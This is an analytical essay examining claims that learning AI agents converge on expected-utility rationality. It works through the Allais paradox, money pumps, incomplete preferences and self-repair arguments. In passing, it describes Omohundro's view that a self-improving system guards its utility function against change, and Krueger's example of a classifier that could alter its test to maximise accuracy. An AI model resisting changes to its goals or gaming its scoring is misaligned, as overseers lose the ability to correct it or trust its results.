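# Does learning make AI agents less boundedly rational than humans?

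## The claim that learning machines become rational economic agents

Economists often model a person as *homo economicus*, a decision-maker with settled goals who weighs every option by its likely results and takes the best one. Real people depart from this model in regular ways. For example, many choose differently when the same options are worded differently, or trust their own guesses too much. A *cognitive bias* is a systematic, predictable departure from a stated standard of correct belief or consistent choice, and behavioural economics developed around the study of these biases.

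Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) adopted the economists' ideal of the rational agent. They commonly define their subject as the design of agents, meaning systems that take in information about their surroundings and act on it, and they usually give those agents a numerical quantity to maximise. Many of the agents also learn through a training procedure that adjusts them in response to their mistakes. Some economists and AI researchers therefore predict that learning machines will lose their biases over time until they behave like the agent in economics textbooks. They argue that people keep their biases because they have little power to rebuild their own minds, a limit that does not apply to a machine that learns from error.

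Writers who make versions of this claim mean different things by "learning" and "rational", and some claim much less than others.

### What the authors claimed

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist whose company Self-Aware Systems worked on self-improving software, made an early, strong version of this claim in a conference talk, *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007). He considered systems of every design then in use, including neural networks, evolutionary algorithms and theorem-provers, and said that self-improvement "causes all systems to converge onto this small class of rational economic systems". He argued that an agent with inconsistent preferences can lose resources for nothing, and that a system able to redesign itself will try to remove this fault. On his account, evolution makes animals rational only in the situations their ancestors met, whereas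 a self-improving system would look for its weak points in advance.

Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) uses softer wording. It states that systems "will work to become increasingly rational" and that one with sufficient power should aim to come close to optimal behaviour, which is a weaker claim than saying it will behave optimally.

The computer scientists David Parkes and Michael Wellman named the machine version of *homo economicus* *machina economicus*. In *Economic reasoning and artificial intelligence* (2015), they wrote that AI researchers "aim to construct a synthetic homo economicus". They asked what would follow if this succeeded, or came close enough for economists' models to be useful, without claiming that it would. In that case, they thought, economic theory might fit machines better than it fits people. Parkes said outright in a Harvard SEAS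 interview, *The unintended consequences of rationality* (2015), that "we don't believe that the AI will be fully rational". He said that some problems are too hard for anyone to solve optimally, and that perfect rationality in many complex settings "will almost surely remain" out of reach. His example of a success was a program that had effectively solved one restricted, two-player form of poker after decades of research.

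The economist Naudé (2023) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making* that AI agents "have fewer cognitive biases than humans, and can unlearn these". He argued that designers can give the agents mechanisms for correcting errors, and that these "will inevitably drive them to Homo Economicus". He also argued that others can exploit an agent that does not try to maximise expected utility (defined below), and that evolutionary pressure will eventually remove such agents from the population.

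Naudé relies on Omohundro for the claim that learning machines "inevitably" become rational economic agents. Omohundro defined a self-improving system as one that understands its own behaviour and can change itself for the better. Naudé applies the conclusion to deep learning and reinforcement learning in general, because he counts anything that learns as a self-improving system. But a neural network in ordinary training does not examine its own design. An outside procedure measures its errors on a task and adjusts its parameters to reduce them, so the procedure has no basis for correcting an inconsistency that never worsens performance on that task. Later in the same paper, Naudé wrote that AI could not yet do recursive self-improvement. So Omohundro's argument, even if it is sound, did not yet cover the systems to which Naudé applied it.

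Other passages in Naudé fit poorly with the claim that learning machines inevitably become rational economic agents. He calls learning an imperfect process and reports a simulation in which agents that had learned to save well at low wealth saved badly when the experimenter moved them to high wealth, and vice versa. He also concludes that expected-utility theory confines AI to what the statistician Leonard Savage called "small worlds", settings in which an agent can think through every contingency before it acts. An agent that matches the rational ideal in such a setting could behave quite differently outside it.

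### Expected utility and its four axioms

To say that a machine "becomes *homo economicus*" is to make a precise claim, because economists have a precise account of the ideal. Call any option with uncertain results a *gamble*. Suppose that it leads to outcomes x₁, x₂, … with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, and that a number u(x) records how much the agent values each outcome. The *expected utility* of the gamble is then

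p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …

An *expected-utility maximiser* is an agent that chooses as if it were picking the gamble for which this sum is highest, whether or not it actually calculates the sum.

The idea is older than modern economics. In the eighteenth century Daniel Bernoulli considered a game in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads and then pays the player 2ⁿ dollars, where n is the number of tosses. The chance of needing n tosses is 1/2ⁿ, so each possible length of game adds one dollar to the average payout. The average is therefore infinite, yet nobody would pay very much to play. Bernoulli's answer was that people value each extra dollar less the more they get. If the utility of a prize is its logarithm, for example, the game is worth only as much as a guaranteed four dollars.

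Bernoulli's solution also explains why risk aversion, often mistaken for a bias, can be rational. A cautious person offered either 40 dollars for certain or a coin toss for 100 dollars takes the 40, although the toss is worth 50 dollars on average. An expected-utility maximiser whose utility is the square root of the money makes the same choice, because the toss has an expected utility of ½ × 10 = 5 and the sure 40 dollars has a utility of about 6.3. Risk aversion of this sort is a taste, and the theory allows for it. To show that a person or a machine departs from the ideal, an experiment would therefore have to find a pattern of choices that no utility function fits, not just a preference for safe options.

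John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out in the 1940s exactly which patterns those are. They started from an agent's preferences between gambles and laid down four conditions, the *rationality axioms*. Demski gives a compact statement of them on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI safety. For any gambles L, M and N:

- Completeness: the agent prefers L to M, or prefers M to L, or is indifferent between them.
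- Transitivity: if it likes L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, then it likes L at least as much as N.
- Continuity: if it ranks L above M and M above N, then some mixture of L and N is exactly as good to it as M.
- Independence: if it likes L at least as much as M, then it likes "L with probability p, otherwise N" at least as much as "M with probability p, otherwise N", and the same holds in the other direction (for any p above zero).

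An agent that meets all four conditions chooses as if it maximised expected utility, and an expected-utility maximiser meets all four. *Von-Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Theorem* (Parsert and Kaliszyk, 2018) proves both directions in a form that a computer can check, and combines completeness and transitivity under the name "rationality".

When Naudé states the theorem, he lists completeness, transitivity and continuity but omits independence. The omission matters for what he goes on to claim, because an agent that satisfies only those three conditions can rank every gamble without cycles and still not maximise expected utility. Adding independence forces the value of a gamble to be the probability-weighted sum of the values of its outcomes. People are also well known for violating this axiom.

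### The Allais choices

The French economist Maurice Allais published the classic case in 1953. There are two separate choices. In one, a person picks between A and B:

- A: $1 million for certain.
- B: an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing.

In the other, the person picks between C and D:

- C: an 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing.
- D: a 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing.

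Many people choose A over B because they see no reason to risk a certain fortune. They also choose D over C because a 10% chance feels much like an 11% chance, while D's prize feels much larger. Each choice looks sensible by itself, but no utility function is consistent with both.

Write u(0), u(1) and u(5) for the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. A person who prefers A to B must have

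u(1) > 0.89 u(1) + 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0).

Taking 0.89 u(1) from both sides leaves

0.11 u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0).

A person who prefers D to C must have

0.10 u(5) + 0.90 u(0) > 0.11 u(1) + 0.89 u(0),

and taking 0.89 u(0) from both sides leaves

0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0) > 0.11 u(1).

This is the previous inequality with its sign turned round, so the two cannot both hold, whatever the three utilities are.

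The zero point and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, so we can set u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1. Preferring A to B then means u(5) is below 1.1, while preferring D to C means it is above 1.1. A very cautious person can choose A and C, and a bolder one B and D, but no fixed degree of caution leads to both A and D.

Laying the gambles out as a lottery with 100 tickets shows where independence comes in.

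| Gamble | 89 tickets | 10 tickets | 1 ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $1 million | $5 million | nothing |
| C | nothing | $1 million | $1 million |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Within each pair, the 89 tickets pay the same whichever gamble the person picks. Without those tickets, A is identical to C, and B to D. Under independence, a result common to both options cannot affect the choice between them, so anyone who takes A must also take C. A person who takes A and D violates independence, but can still satisfy the other three axioms and would therefore count as an expected-utility maximiser under Naudé's shortened list.

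Allais did not think the pattern was a mistake, and a standard defense of it appeals to regret. Someone who wins nothing in B has given up a certain million and will regret it for years, whereas someone who wins nothing in D was probably going to get nothing anyway. If those are two different outcomes, they may have different utilities. Suppose nothing with regret has a utility of −2, plain nothing 0, $1 million 1 and $5 million 1.2. Then the expected utility is 1 for A and 0.99 for B, and 0.12 for D and 0.11 for C, so preferring A to B and D to C is no longer contradictory.

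If an analyst may split outcomes as finely as they like, almost any behaviour fits some utility function, and the claim that a machine maximises expected utility rules out almost nothing. A test for consistency therefore needs a fixed description of the outcomes (usually just the money), and its result depends on that description.

### Wrong beliefs and inconsistent preferences

Omohundro stressed that a rational agent separates its utility function, which describes what it wants, from its probabilities, which describe what it believes. An agent's errors can likewise be in its utility function or in its probabilities.

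One of his examples is a driver choosing between two freeways. If she thinks the first is usually clear at five o'clock, but it is usually jammed, she has made a *belief error*, a wrong probability judgement. Her preferences may still satisfy every axiom. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, theorists often take the probabilities in the expected-utility formula to be the agent's own degrees of belief, though von Neumann and Morgenstern took them to be objective chances. On the degrees-of-belief reading, an agent can maximise expected utility perfectly even if nearly all its beliefs are wrong.

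A *preference error* is a set of choices that no single utility function can explain. The Allais pattern is one, if its outcomes are described in the usual way. Another of Omohundro's examples is an agent that prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. These preferences violate transitivity, which can expose the agent to a *money pump*, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it with a sure loss.

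Experience affects these two kinds of error very differently. After enough evenings in traffic, the driver will revise her estimate. The Allais chooser already knows all the probabilities, so has no facts left to learn from experience. Someone who takes A always gets the million, and someone who takes D usually gets nothing, as the stated odds led them to expect. Neither result reveals the error, because the error is an inconsistency between the two choices. It takes a rival who profits from the inconsistency, a trainer who penalises it, or the agent's own reflection to expose it. A trainer who rewards only the average sum of money won will, if the training works, produce an agent that takes B and D. That agent is consistent, but only because it has picked up the trainer's scoring rule. Naudé writes that AI agents learn where they have gone wrong and correct for it. That describes belief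 errors well, but it is doubtful how far it applies to preference errors.

In the Ellsberg paradox, named after Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people prefer betting on red to betting on black, but also prefer betting on "black or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow". The first preference implies that red is likelier than black, and the second that black is likelier than red, so no single set of probabilities accounts for both. Naudé suggests that AI largely escapes the paradox because designers who use artificial agents have already excluded human ones. This assumes that artificial agents don't share the human preferences. A system that learned from human choices or writing could well have acquired them, and it would have to be tested to find out.

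Computational limits are also distinct from biases. In 1955 Herbert Simon proposed that economists replace their all-knowing agent with one of limited knowledge and ability. *Bounded rationality* is decision-making with only the information, time and computation the agent has. A chess program that looks eight moves ahead and plays the best line it finds is boundedly rational, but it may have none of the biases known from psychology. Conversely, unlimited computing power would not stop an agent from taking A and D, since the arithmetic is trivial and is not the cause of that choice. Naudé grants that AI agents remain bounded and expects them to face fewer computational limits than people do. That may well be right, but it would not show that they have fewer biases.

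### Convergent rationality

In *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"* (2019), the machine-learning researcher David Krueger observed that natural and artificial intelligences tend to learn over time, and asked whether they also tend to become more rational as they do. He called the thesis that they do *convergent rationality*. He considered Omohundro its classic advocate, but was himself inclined to doubt it.

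Krueger's main example was a program that learns to sort items into categories and is scored on accuracy. On most real data, perfect accuracy is impossible unless the program alters the test, for instance by making every item belong to one category. An agent that valued accuracy above everything else would do this if given the chance. In Krueger's experience, typical programs of this sort did not, even when they could. The observation dates from 2019 and concerns systems that only label things, so it is weak evidence about later systems trained to act over many steps. It does show that a system can keep improving at its task without becoming an agent that pursues the score by any available means.

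Krueger thought that imperfectly rational agents will sometimes try to become more rational, but that there may be limits they cannot cross through self-improvement. He compared this to counting up by one, which passes every finite number but never reaches infinity. Similarly, an agent might need to start above a certain level of rationality to end up above it. He also said that rationality seems largely a design choice, since engineers can build an agent that ignores the future or reasons from a flawed model of its surroundings. He thought a machine could have many cognitive biases and still thoroughly outcompete people.

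The replies showed that "rational" was ambiguous. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, took it to mean competent at pursuing goals, and on that reading he broadly accepted the thesis for advanced agents. But he denied that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem supports it, calling the theorem "vacuous in this setting". This is the regret problem from the Allais case on a larger scale, because any behaviour maximises some utility function if the function is contrived enough. Shah's own reason for accepting the thesis was that people want goals achieved and will build systems that pursue them. Krueger accepted the technical point but answered that in practice researchers can still identify goal-directed agents and their biases. He also conceded that his thesis was probably several theses that nobody had yet separated.

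For the question of bias, at least three need separating:

- AI agents are less biased than people are now.
- More learning makes an AI agent less biased.
- The process ends in expected-utility maximisation.

Naudé asserts all of these claims within a few pages. Omohundro's argument is mainly about where the process ends, and it concerns systems that can redesign themselves. Parkes and Wellman come closest to comparing machines with people, and they state the comparison conditionally.

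Some of these claims can be true while others are false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people make the inconsistent pair of Allais choices 50% of the time and a certain AI system makes it 10% of the time. The system is less biased than people on that test. If further training leaves the rate at 10%, learning has stopped helping. If training lowers the rate to 6%, then 5.5%, then 5.2%, and it keeps falling towards 5% without reaching it, more learning always makes the system less biased, but the system never becomes an expected-utility maximiser. A system could also start out less biased than people and get worse if later training rewards behaviour that conflicts with consistency.

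They also need different evidence. To compare machines with people, a researcher gives both the same problems under the same conditions. To find out what learning does, the researcher has to test one system at several stages of its training, because two finished systems differ in too many other ways. The claim about the end point is much harder to test. A system that has passed every test so far may fail the next one, and if it does, a defender of the claim can reply that it has not yet learned enough. The case for the claim therefore has to rest on a mechanism that keeps removing inconsistencies as long as any remain. Omohundro proposed that an inconsistent agent suffers losses and then repairs itself.

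## Whether inconsistent agents are exploited and repair themselves

Omohundro argues that inconsistent preferences waste resources, that an agent able to inspect and change itself will find and remove the waste, and that the resulting agent maximises expected utility.

In the *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, from 2007, he granted that it is hard to argue that an AI system that evolved in some complicated way will obey a particular list of axioms. He thought it more persuasive to show that breaking them wastes resources. He used the word "vulnerability" for anything that uses up an agent's resources without benefit, as the agent itself judges it. Nearly every goal takes space, time, matter and energy to pursue, so nearly every agent would have a reason to get rid of its vulnerabilities.

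### Circular preferences and Dutch books

An agent that prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley can lose all its money by acting on those preferences. If each drive costs $1 and the agent values each improvement at more than $1, it will pay for every drive because it prefers the next city to the one it is in. If it starts in Palo Alto with $30, it drives to San Francisco, then to Berkeley, then back to Palo Alto, where it has $27 and the same preferences as before. It then repeats the loop, and after ten loops it has no money left.

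This can happen without anyone cheating the agent. But Omohundro (2009) added in *AGI-08 Talk* that rivals have an incentive to look for such loops and profit from them.

An agent that looks ahead can sometimes avoid being exploited. Suppose a taxi driver offers the three rides once each, in order, and leaves for good if the agent refuses one. The agent can reason backwards from the last offer. In Berkeley it would accept the ride to Palo Alto, so accepting the ride to Berkeley means ending up in Palo Alto. It prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, so it takes the first ride, to San Francisco, and refuses the second, losing nothing it minds losing.

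The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz found a way round this defence, which Dougherty (2014), in *A Deluxe Money Pump*, illustrates with an ice-cream seller who repeats any offer that the customer refuses. In the taxi version, the driver calls three times and always offers the next ride from wherever the agent happens to be. On the third call the agent will accept, since it always prefers the next city. Now consider the second call:

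- If the agent is in San Francisco, accepting leads to Berkeley and then Palo Alto, while refusing leads to Berkeley. It prefers Palo Alto to Berkeley, so it accepts.
- If it is still in Palo Alto, accepting leads to San Francisco and then Berkeley, while refusing leads to San Francisco. It prefers Berkeley, so it accepts.

On the first call, then, the agent foresees that accepting means three rides ending in Palo Alto and refusing means two rides ending in Berkeley. It prefers Palo Alto, so it accepts and ends up back where it started with $3 less.

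The weakness of this result is that reasoning backwards requires the agent to trust its own future rationality even at points it could reach only by acting irrationally. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) acknowledge this in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* and present another pump that does not depend on this assumption. The case against outright circular preferences is therefore fairly strong, at least when someone keeps making the offers.

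Inconsistent beliefs can also be exploited. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that an agent accepts one at a time and that together lose it money whatever happens. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and a 60% chance of dry weather. It will pay up to 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and the same for one worth $1 if it stays dry. A bookmaker sells it both for $1.20. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the agent loses 20 cents either way. If the agent gives each outcome only a 40% chance, it will sell the bookmaker both tickets for 80 cents and then have to pay out $1. The bookmaker can guarantee a profit like this unless the two probabilities add up to 100%.

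A Dutch book works only against inconsistent beliefs. Someone who gives rain and no rain a 50% chance each, when the chance of rain is really 90%, is wrong but consistent, so no bookmaker can guarantee a profit from them. A well-informed bookmaker will still win on average, and consistency does not prevent that.

The Allais choices can cost money too. Suppose an agent holds gamble C, the 11% chance of $1 million, and pays $1 to exchange it for D, the 10% chance of $5 million. Someone then announces whether the winning ticket is among the 89 that pay nothing under either gamble. If it is, the agent wins nothing and has lost $1. If it is not, the agent has ten chances in eleven of $5 million. If, like many people who choose A over B, it would rather have a certain $1 million, it pays another $1 to switch back to C and ends with $1 million minus $2. Either way, it would have done better to keep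 C. An agent that foresaw the second exchange would refuse the first, so this simple version works only on agents that don't look ahead.

### Inconsistent agents that avoid a sure loss

These cases show that some inconsistent agents incur losses, but Omohundro's argument requires that every agent that fails to maximise expected utility be open to a loss. AI safety writers often support this claim by citing "coherence theorems". In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley, posting as EJT, checked the theorems they cite and concluded that none of them proves it.

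The claim concerns *dominated strategies*. One strategy dominates another if it is better in some respect that the agent cares about and worse in none. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is not about dominated strategies, and it does not describe what happens to an agent that breaks an axiom. The same is true of Leonard Savage's theorem, which differs in deriving the agent's probabilities from its preferences. Dutch book arguments do involve sure losses, but they constrain beliefs, not preferences. The *complete class theorem* comes closest to supporting the claim. It shows that a policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities that gives every possible state a probability above zero. But it assumes that the agent's preferences are already complete and transitive.

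Thornley finds the same gap in Omohundro's own proof. Omohundro assumed completeness without arguing for it, by treating non-circular preferences as though they ranked every option. He also left out continuity.

Several readers objected that this was a quarrel about the word "theorem", and one wrote that hardly anybody believes all advanced AI must maximise expected utility in every situation. Thornley replied that he was attacking a weaker claim, that every agent that doesn't maximise expected utility would choose a dominated strategy in at least one situation, however unlikely. If he is right, some agents could break the axioms and be safe from every possible money pump, which is a more serious problem for the argument than money pumps being rare.

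His main candidate is an agent with incomplete preferences. Suppose a woman can have either a Fabergé egg or her long-lost wedding album and prefers neither. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it. But she might well prefer neither even with the extra dollar, in which case she has what Thornley calls a *preferential gap*, and her preferences are incomplete. She can have this gap even if she must eventually pick one, because people can pick arbitrarily.

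She prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone, but has no preference between the album and either of them. She starts with the egg and the dollar, and a trader offers her the album in exchange for both. She has no objection, so she may agree. The trader then offers her the egg alone in exchange for the album, and she may agree again. If she makes both trades, she ends up with the egg but without the dollar.

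However, her preferences don't require her to accept both offers. Thornley suggests that such an agent should never choose an option it likes strictly less than one it has already turned down. Under this rule, once she has given up A, she refuses A-minus and keeps the album. She doesn't lose anything she wants by refusing, because she did not prefer A-minus to the album.

The rule could force her to act against her preferences only if she gave up A and then found that everything on offer was worse than A. An agent that knows which offers are coming and reasons backwards would not have given up A in that case. The argument also requires the agent's strict preferences to be transitive, as the example of the agent driving between cities shows. In Berkeley, having spent $2, it could apply the rule and refuse to return to Palo Alto with $3 less than it started with. That would stop the loop but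 leave the agent in Berkeley when it strictly prefers Palo Alto. Remembering past choices therefore protects an agent with circular preferences only if it overrides one of them, which an agent with gaps in its preferences does not have to do.

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) uses formal theorems to defend agents with gaps in their preferences. He was answering John Wentworth and David Lorell, who had argued that such gaps lead agents to play strictly dominated strategies. Wentworth had earlier suggested a simpler rule, to trade only for something strictly better. Thornley points out that this rule stops the trader above but fails with a generous one. If a trader offers the album for the egg, and then the egg plus a dollar for the album, the agent refuses the first trade and never gets the dollar.

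The philosopher Johan Gustafsson takes the opposite view. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), he claims that there are compelling money pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence. He supports the one for completeness with a principle called *decision-tree separability*, under which whether a choice is rational depends only on the outcomes the agent can still reach. In Thornley's account of the reasoning, once the woman holds the album, she can no longer get A, so taking A-minus cannot be irrational. But it is irrational to end up with A-minus when she could have had A, and any irrational sequence of choices must contain an irrational choice. Since the last choice was not irrational, giving up A must have been. She is therefore rationally required to keep A whenever the alternative is a later choice between A-minus and B. Gustafsson uses this requirement to build a second pump, in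 which she must, given her preferences, take the losing option at each step.

The argument depends on separability, the assumption that an agent's past choices don't affect its present ones. Separability has some appeal as a rule of rationality, for much the same reason that people should ignore money they have already spent. But Omohundro is predicting what machines will do, and a machine with a memory can take its past choices into account. Thornley notes that an agent following his rule does take them into account, so even the second pump fails against it. The post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* makes the same objection.

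A better reply to Thornley came from a commenter who argued that, after enough choices, an agent with incomplete preferences will behave just like one with complete preferences. Once it has passed over the egg for the album, it will act as if the album were worth at least as much. Another commenter, under *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, thought that Petersen's proposal only makes this happen from the first step. If so, the gaps in its preferences would make little difference to predicting what the agent does. Thornley answered that an observer must first decide what the agent's preferences are about, such as flavours of ice cream or whole sequences of trades. If they are about sequences, the agent looks consistent, but so does an agent that keeps trading in a circle, and then the money-pump argument can't be used to predict anything.

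Thornley has the stronger argument about Omohundro's proof, though perhaps not about how agents behave. An agent that fills gaps in its preferences as it goes has not found and repaired a fault, but its behaviour may end up hard to tell apart from that of an agent that has.

The continuity axiom is also in doubt. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) suspects that the money pump for completeness works for his purposes, but he rejects Omohundro's conclusion because nobody has found a pump for continuity. An agent violates continuity if, for example, it will not accept any risk of some catastrophe, however small, in exchange for an ordinary benefit. It would pay a penny to escape a 10% risk and the same penny to escape a 0.01% risk. That looks odd, but the agent gets something it values for the penny, so there is no sure loss. Bales gives the example of a machine that assigns infinite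 disvalue to infinite suffering. A swindler might offer it an infinite benefit for £100, but the machine would have to compare the offer with other uses of the money, and the offer would probably not be the best one.

### When repair is worth the cost

Even when a vulnerability is real, the agent has to find it and fix it. Omohundro expected machines to be much better at this than evolved animals. He described a bird that mistook its reflection in a car's shiny bumper for a rival and flew at it for hours, then came back every day for a month. Evolution had not removed the habit because the bird's ancestors had not lived around bumpers. He thought a self-improving system could find such a problem before encountering it, because it would consider every situation it might meet. In the later talk he qualified this, saying that the system has an incentive to remove all its irrationalities "if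 it is not too expensive in terms of resources".

Bales argues that avoiding exploitation entirely will often take too many resources. He is writing about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with at least roughly human cognitive abilities. He accepts that developers will put great effort into making such systems competent and that this will probably make them less exploitable, but he doubts that it will make them fully immune.

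One reason is that immunity to exploitation is less valuable than it seems. Exploitable preferences harm an agent only if events or other agents lead it into a losing series of choices. If an agent's circular preferences concern a rare mineral, only someone with access to the mineral can exploit them. Consistency also gives no protection against the usual ways people take advantage of one another, such as fraud, threats of force by states, and informed investors trading with uninformed ones. Bales suggests that effort spent on consistency might do more good if spent on understanding financial markets.

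Suppose the agent driving between cities would have to spend $60 on computing to inspect and rebuild its preferences, and it expects to drive the loop five times in its life. It will lose only $15 in total, so it should leave its preferences as they are. Repair would be worthwhile if it cost less than $15, or if a taxi driver kept taking the agent around the loop until it lost more than $60. Bales adds that satisfying the axioms everywhere would itself take a great deal of computation.

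Bales offers some evidence from organisations, which he admits is only suggestive. Company boards compete hard yet often decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. If Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, then the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, although each member is consistent. Boards still vote, presumably because the danger is small or voting has other advantages. Bales also mentions a finding that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than people do. A possible explanation is that a more intelligent agent draws finer distinctions, which gives its preferences more ways to conflict. If so, extra intelligence could produce inconsistencies as well as remove them.

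Repair has another drawback, which counts against the idea that an agent will want to fix itself. Bales imagines an AI with circular preferences that is designing its successor. In the three-cities example, the designer can break the circle by making its successor prefer Berkeley to Palo Alto. If the successor is in Palo Alto, it will then pay $1 to go to Berkeley. But the designer prefers Palo Alto to Berkeley, so it sees the successor as paying to make things worse. Changing either of the other preferences instead causes the same problem with a different pair of cities.

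Katja Grace, the main author of AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), defends a more modest claim. She argues that inconsistent agents do face some pressure to become consistent, because waste gives them an incentive. For the incentive to change an agent without outside help, she thinks something like these conditions must hold:

- The agent can detect the inconsistency, which may be a logical relation among all its preferences and hard to see.
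- The likely loss is big enough for the agent to give the problem priority.
- The prospect of loss moves the agent to become consistent. It could instead conclude that losing the money was good, since it approved of each exchange.
- The agent is able to alter its own preferences.

Omohundro's bird fails at least the first and last of these. A self-improving machine might meet all of them on one occasion but not on another. Grace writes that the pressure may be so weak that it is often irrelevant.

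She also thinks a reformed agent would resemble the old one but waste less. Someone who values a red ball at anything between ten and fifteen blue ones will probably settle on about twelve. They are unlikely to develop a new desire to ride dolphins, though that would be just as consistent. This is plausible where the conflict is a matter of degree and the agent can settle on a middle value, but the three-city circle has no such value.

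Bales reaches a similar conclusion to Grace. He thinks exploitation could push AI towards behaving like an expected-utility maximiser, especially in situations that come up often or where exploitation is a serious risk. An AI might, for instance, be immune to the tricks people can play on it but remain inconsistent elsewhere. This is a much weaker claim than Omohundro's.

Knowing that an AI maximises expected utility may not yield many predictions either. Bales argues that it yields none until someone specifies what the utility function is like, since any behaviour maximises some utility function. He describes an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get an apple back. As with regret in the Allais case, an observer can explain this by dividing the outcomes more finely, for example by supposing that the agent wants a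 banana at one o'clock, a carrot at two and an apple at three. Ruling that out requires knowing something about the agent's goals, such as that they are simple or that they resemble the goals of existing systems. Bales thinks researchers might learn such things, but they would have to do so by studying AI systems, not from the axioms.

### What an agent recognises as an error

A self-repairing agent has the same difficulty as the observer in telling whether a pattern of choices is a fault. That depends on what the agent wants, and the agent has only its own wants and beliefs to judge by. If it chooses an apple, then a carrot, then an apple because it likes variety, it has nothing to repair.

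Omohundro's account of self-repair is in tension with his claim that a self-improving system will guard its utility function. He reasoned that a future self with different goals would work against the system's present ones. For example, an agent that loves books will protect itself from any change that would make it burn them. But an agent with circular preferences has no single utility function to guard. To become consistent, it must give up something it now prefers, which is the kind of change Omohundro expects agents to resist. He did say that irrationality in a whole system often comes from conflict between parts that are each rational, as on the company board. That explains how circular preferences arise but not which part should give way.

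He also allowed that agents may sometimes rewrite their goals deliberately. For example, an agent could make itself want revenge even when taking revenge would harm it, and let its enemies know so that they leave it alone. Such an agent changes its preferences because it benefits from the change, not because they were inconsistent.

False beliefs can be even harder for an agent to repair by itself. In the discussion of *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"*, a commenter called dxu imagined an agent that is perfectly rational except that its designers have made it certain that 51, which is 3 × 17, is prime. The agent assigns probability 0 to 51 not being prime. No experience can change its mind, because updating on new evidence multiplies that 0 by some measure of how well the evidence fits, which gives 0 again.

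dxu used the case to argue that the error would disappear when the agent designs a successor from scratch. The agent believes that 51 is prime and that any competent reasoner will discover this unaided, so it has no reason to write in a special rule about 51. The successor then does the arithmetic and finds that 51 is not prime.

That works if the agent starts from scratch and does not check the result too closely. An agent that improves itself by editing its existing code would reach the line about 51, judge it true, and leave it in. An agent that tested its successor on questions whose answers it thought it knew would find that the successor denied that 51 is prime, and would take this for a bug. So the error might go or stay, depending on how the agent builds and tests its successor, but the agent does not recognise it as an error in either case.

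Short-sightedness raises a similar problem. Another commenter on Krueger's post suggested that an agent that cares only about the next hour would build a successor that cares only about the first hour after its own creation. Krueger answered that an agent that considers nothing beyond its current decision would probably have no reason to build a successor. Such an agent could drive round the three cities until its money ran out, because each trip is worth more than $1 to it when it sets off and it never adds up its losses.

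Krueger took cases like these as support for his suspicion that self-improvement has limits, and he thought an agent might never be able to endorse a form of reasoning very different from its own. His example, which he credited to Jessica Taylor, was an agent that follows causal decision theory and so weighs only what its actions will cause. Suppose other parties predict how agents will behave and reward those they expect to keep promises. The agent can see that becoming a promise-keeper will improve future predictions. It cannot change past ones, so it has no reason to become an agent that also keeps promises when the reward depends on a past prediction. It therefore changes itself but does not adopt the theory that would have served it best. It would adopt that theory only if it had followed it all along.

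Stuart Armstrong's *Agents that don't become maximisers* describes an agent for which consistency would be a failure. Most agents in decision theory maximise expected utility, but this one aims to keep it between 4 and 6. Designers might find that attractive, since an agent that pushes a quantity to its extreme may do harm along the way. The agent has three actions, worth 0, 5 and 10 units of utility. One of them, picked at random with equal probability, will be unavailable, and the agent must choose between the other two. Suppose it chooses a policy before it knows which two will be available.

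There are three possible pairs and two choices in each, so there are eight policies:

| From 0 and 5 | From 5 and 10 | From 10 and 0 | Expected utility | Transitive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 | No |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 5 | No |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 8.3 | Yes |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 6.7 | Yes |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 6.7 | Yes |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 3.3 | Yes |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 3.3 | Yes |
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 1.7 | Yes |

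Of the eight policies that rank or cycle through the actions, only the two circular ones fall between 4 and 6. Choosing at random would also work, since it averages 5, but the six policies that rank the actions consistently would not. If this agent examined itself for errors, it would have no reason to replace a circular policy with a transitive one.

The example depends on the agent's unusual goal, which has an upper limit that prevents it from becoming a maximiser without loss. An agent that only wants *at least* 4 units can make that change, because a maximiser also gets at least 4 whenever that is possible. Armstrong's design is also unstable. In this set-up, the agent could equally well wait to see which action disappears, then take 5 whenever it can and otherwise pick at random between 0 and 10. With slightly different numbers it would want to rewrite itself, and a reply under the post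 describes the design as highly unstable and likely to turn into something else quickly. The example is therefore a counterexample to the claim that self-modification always leads to expected-utility maximisation, but it gives no reason to expect that anyone will build such agents.

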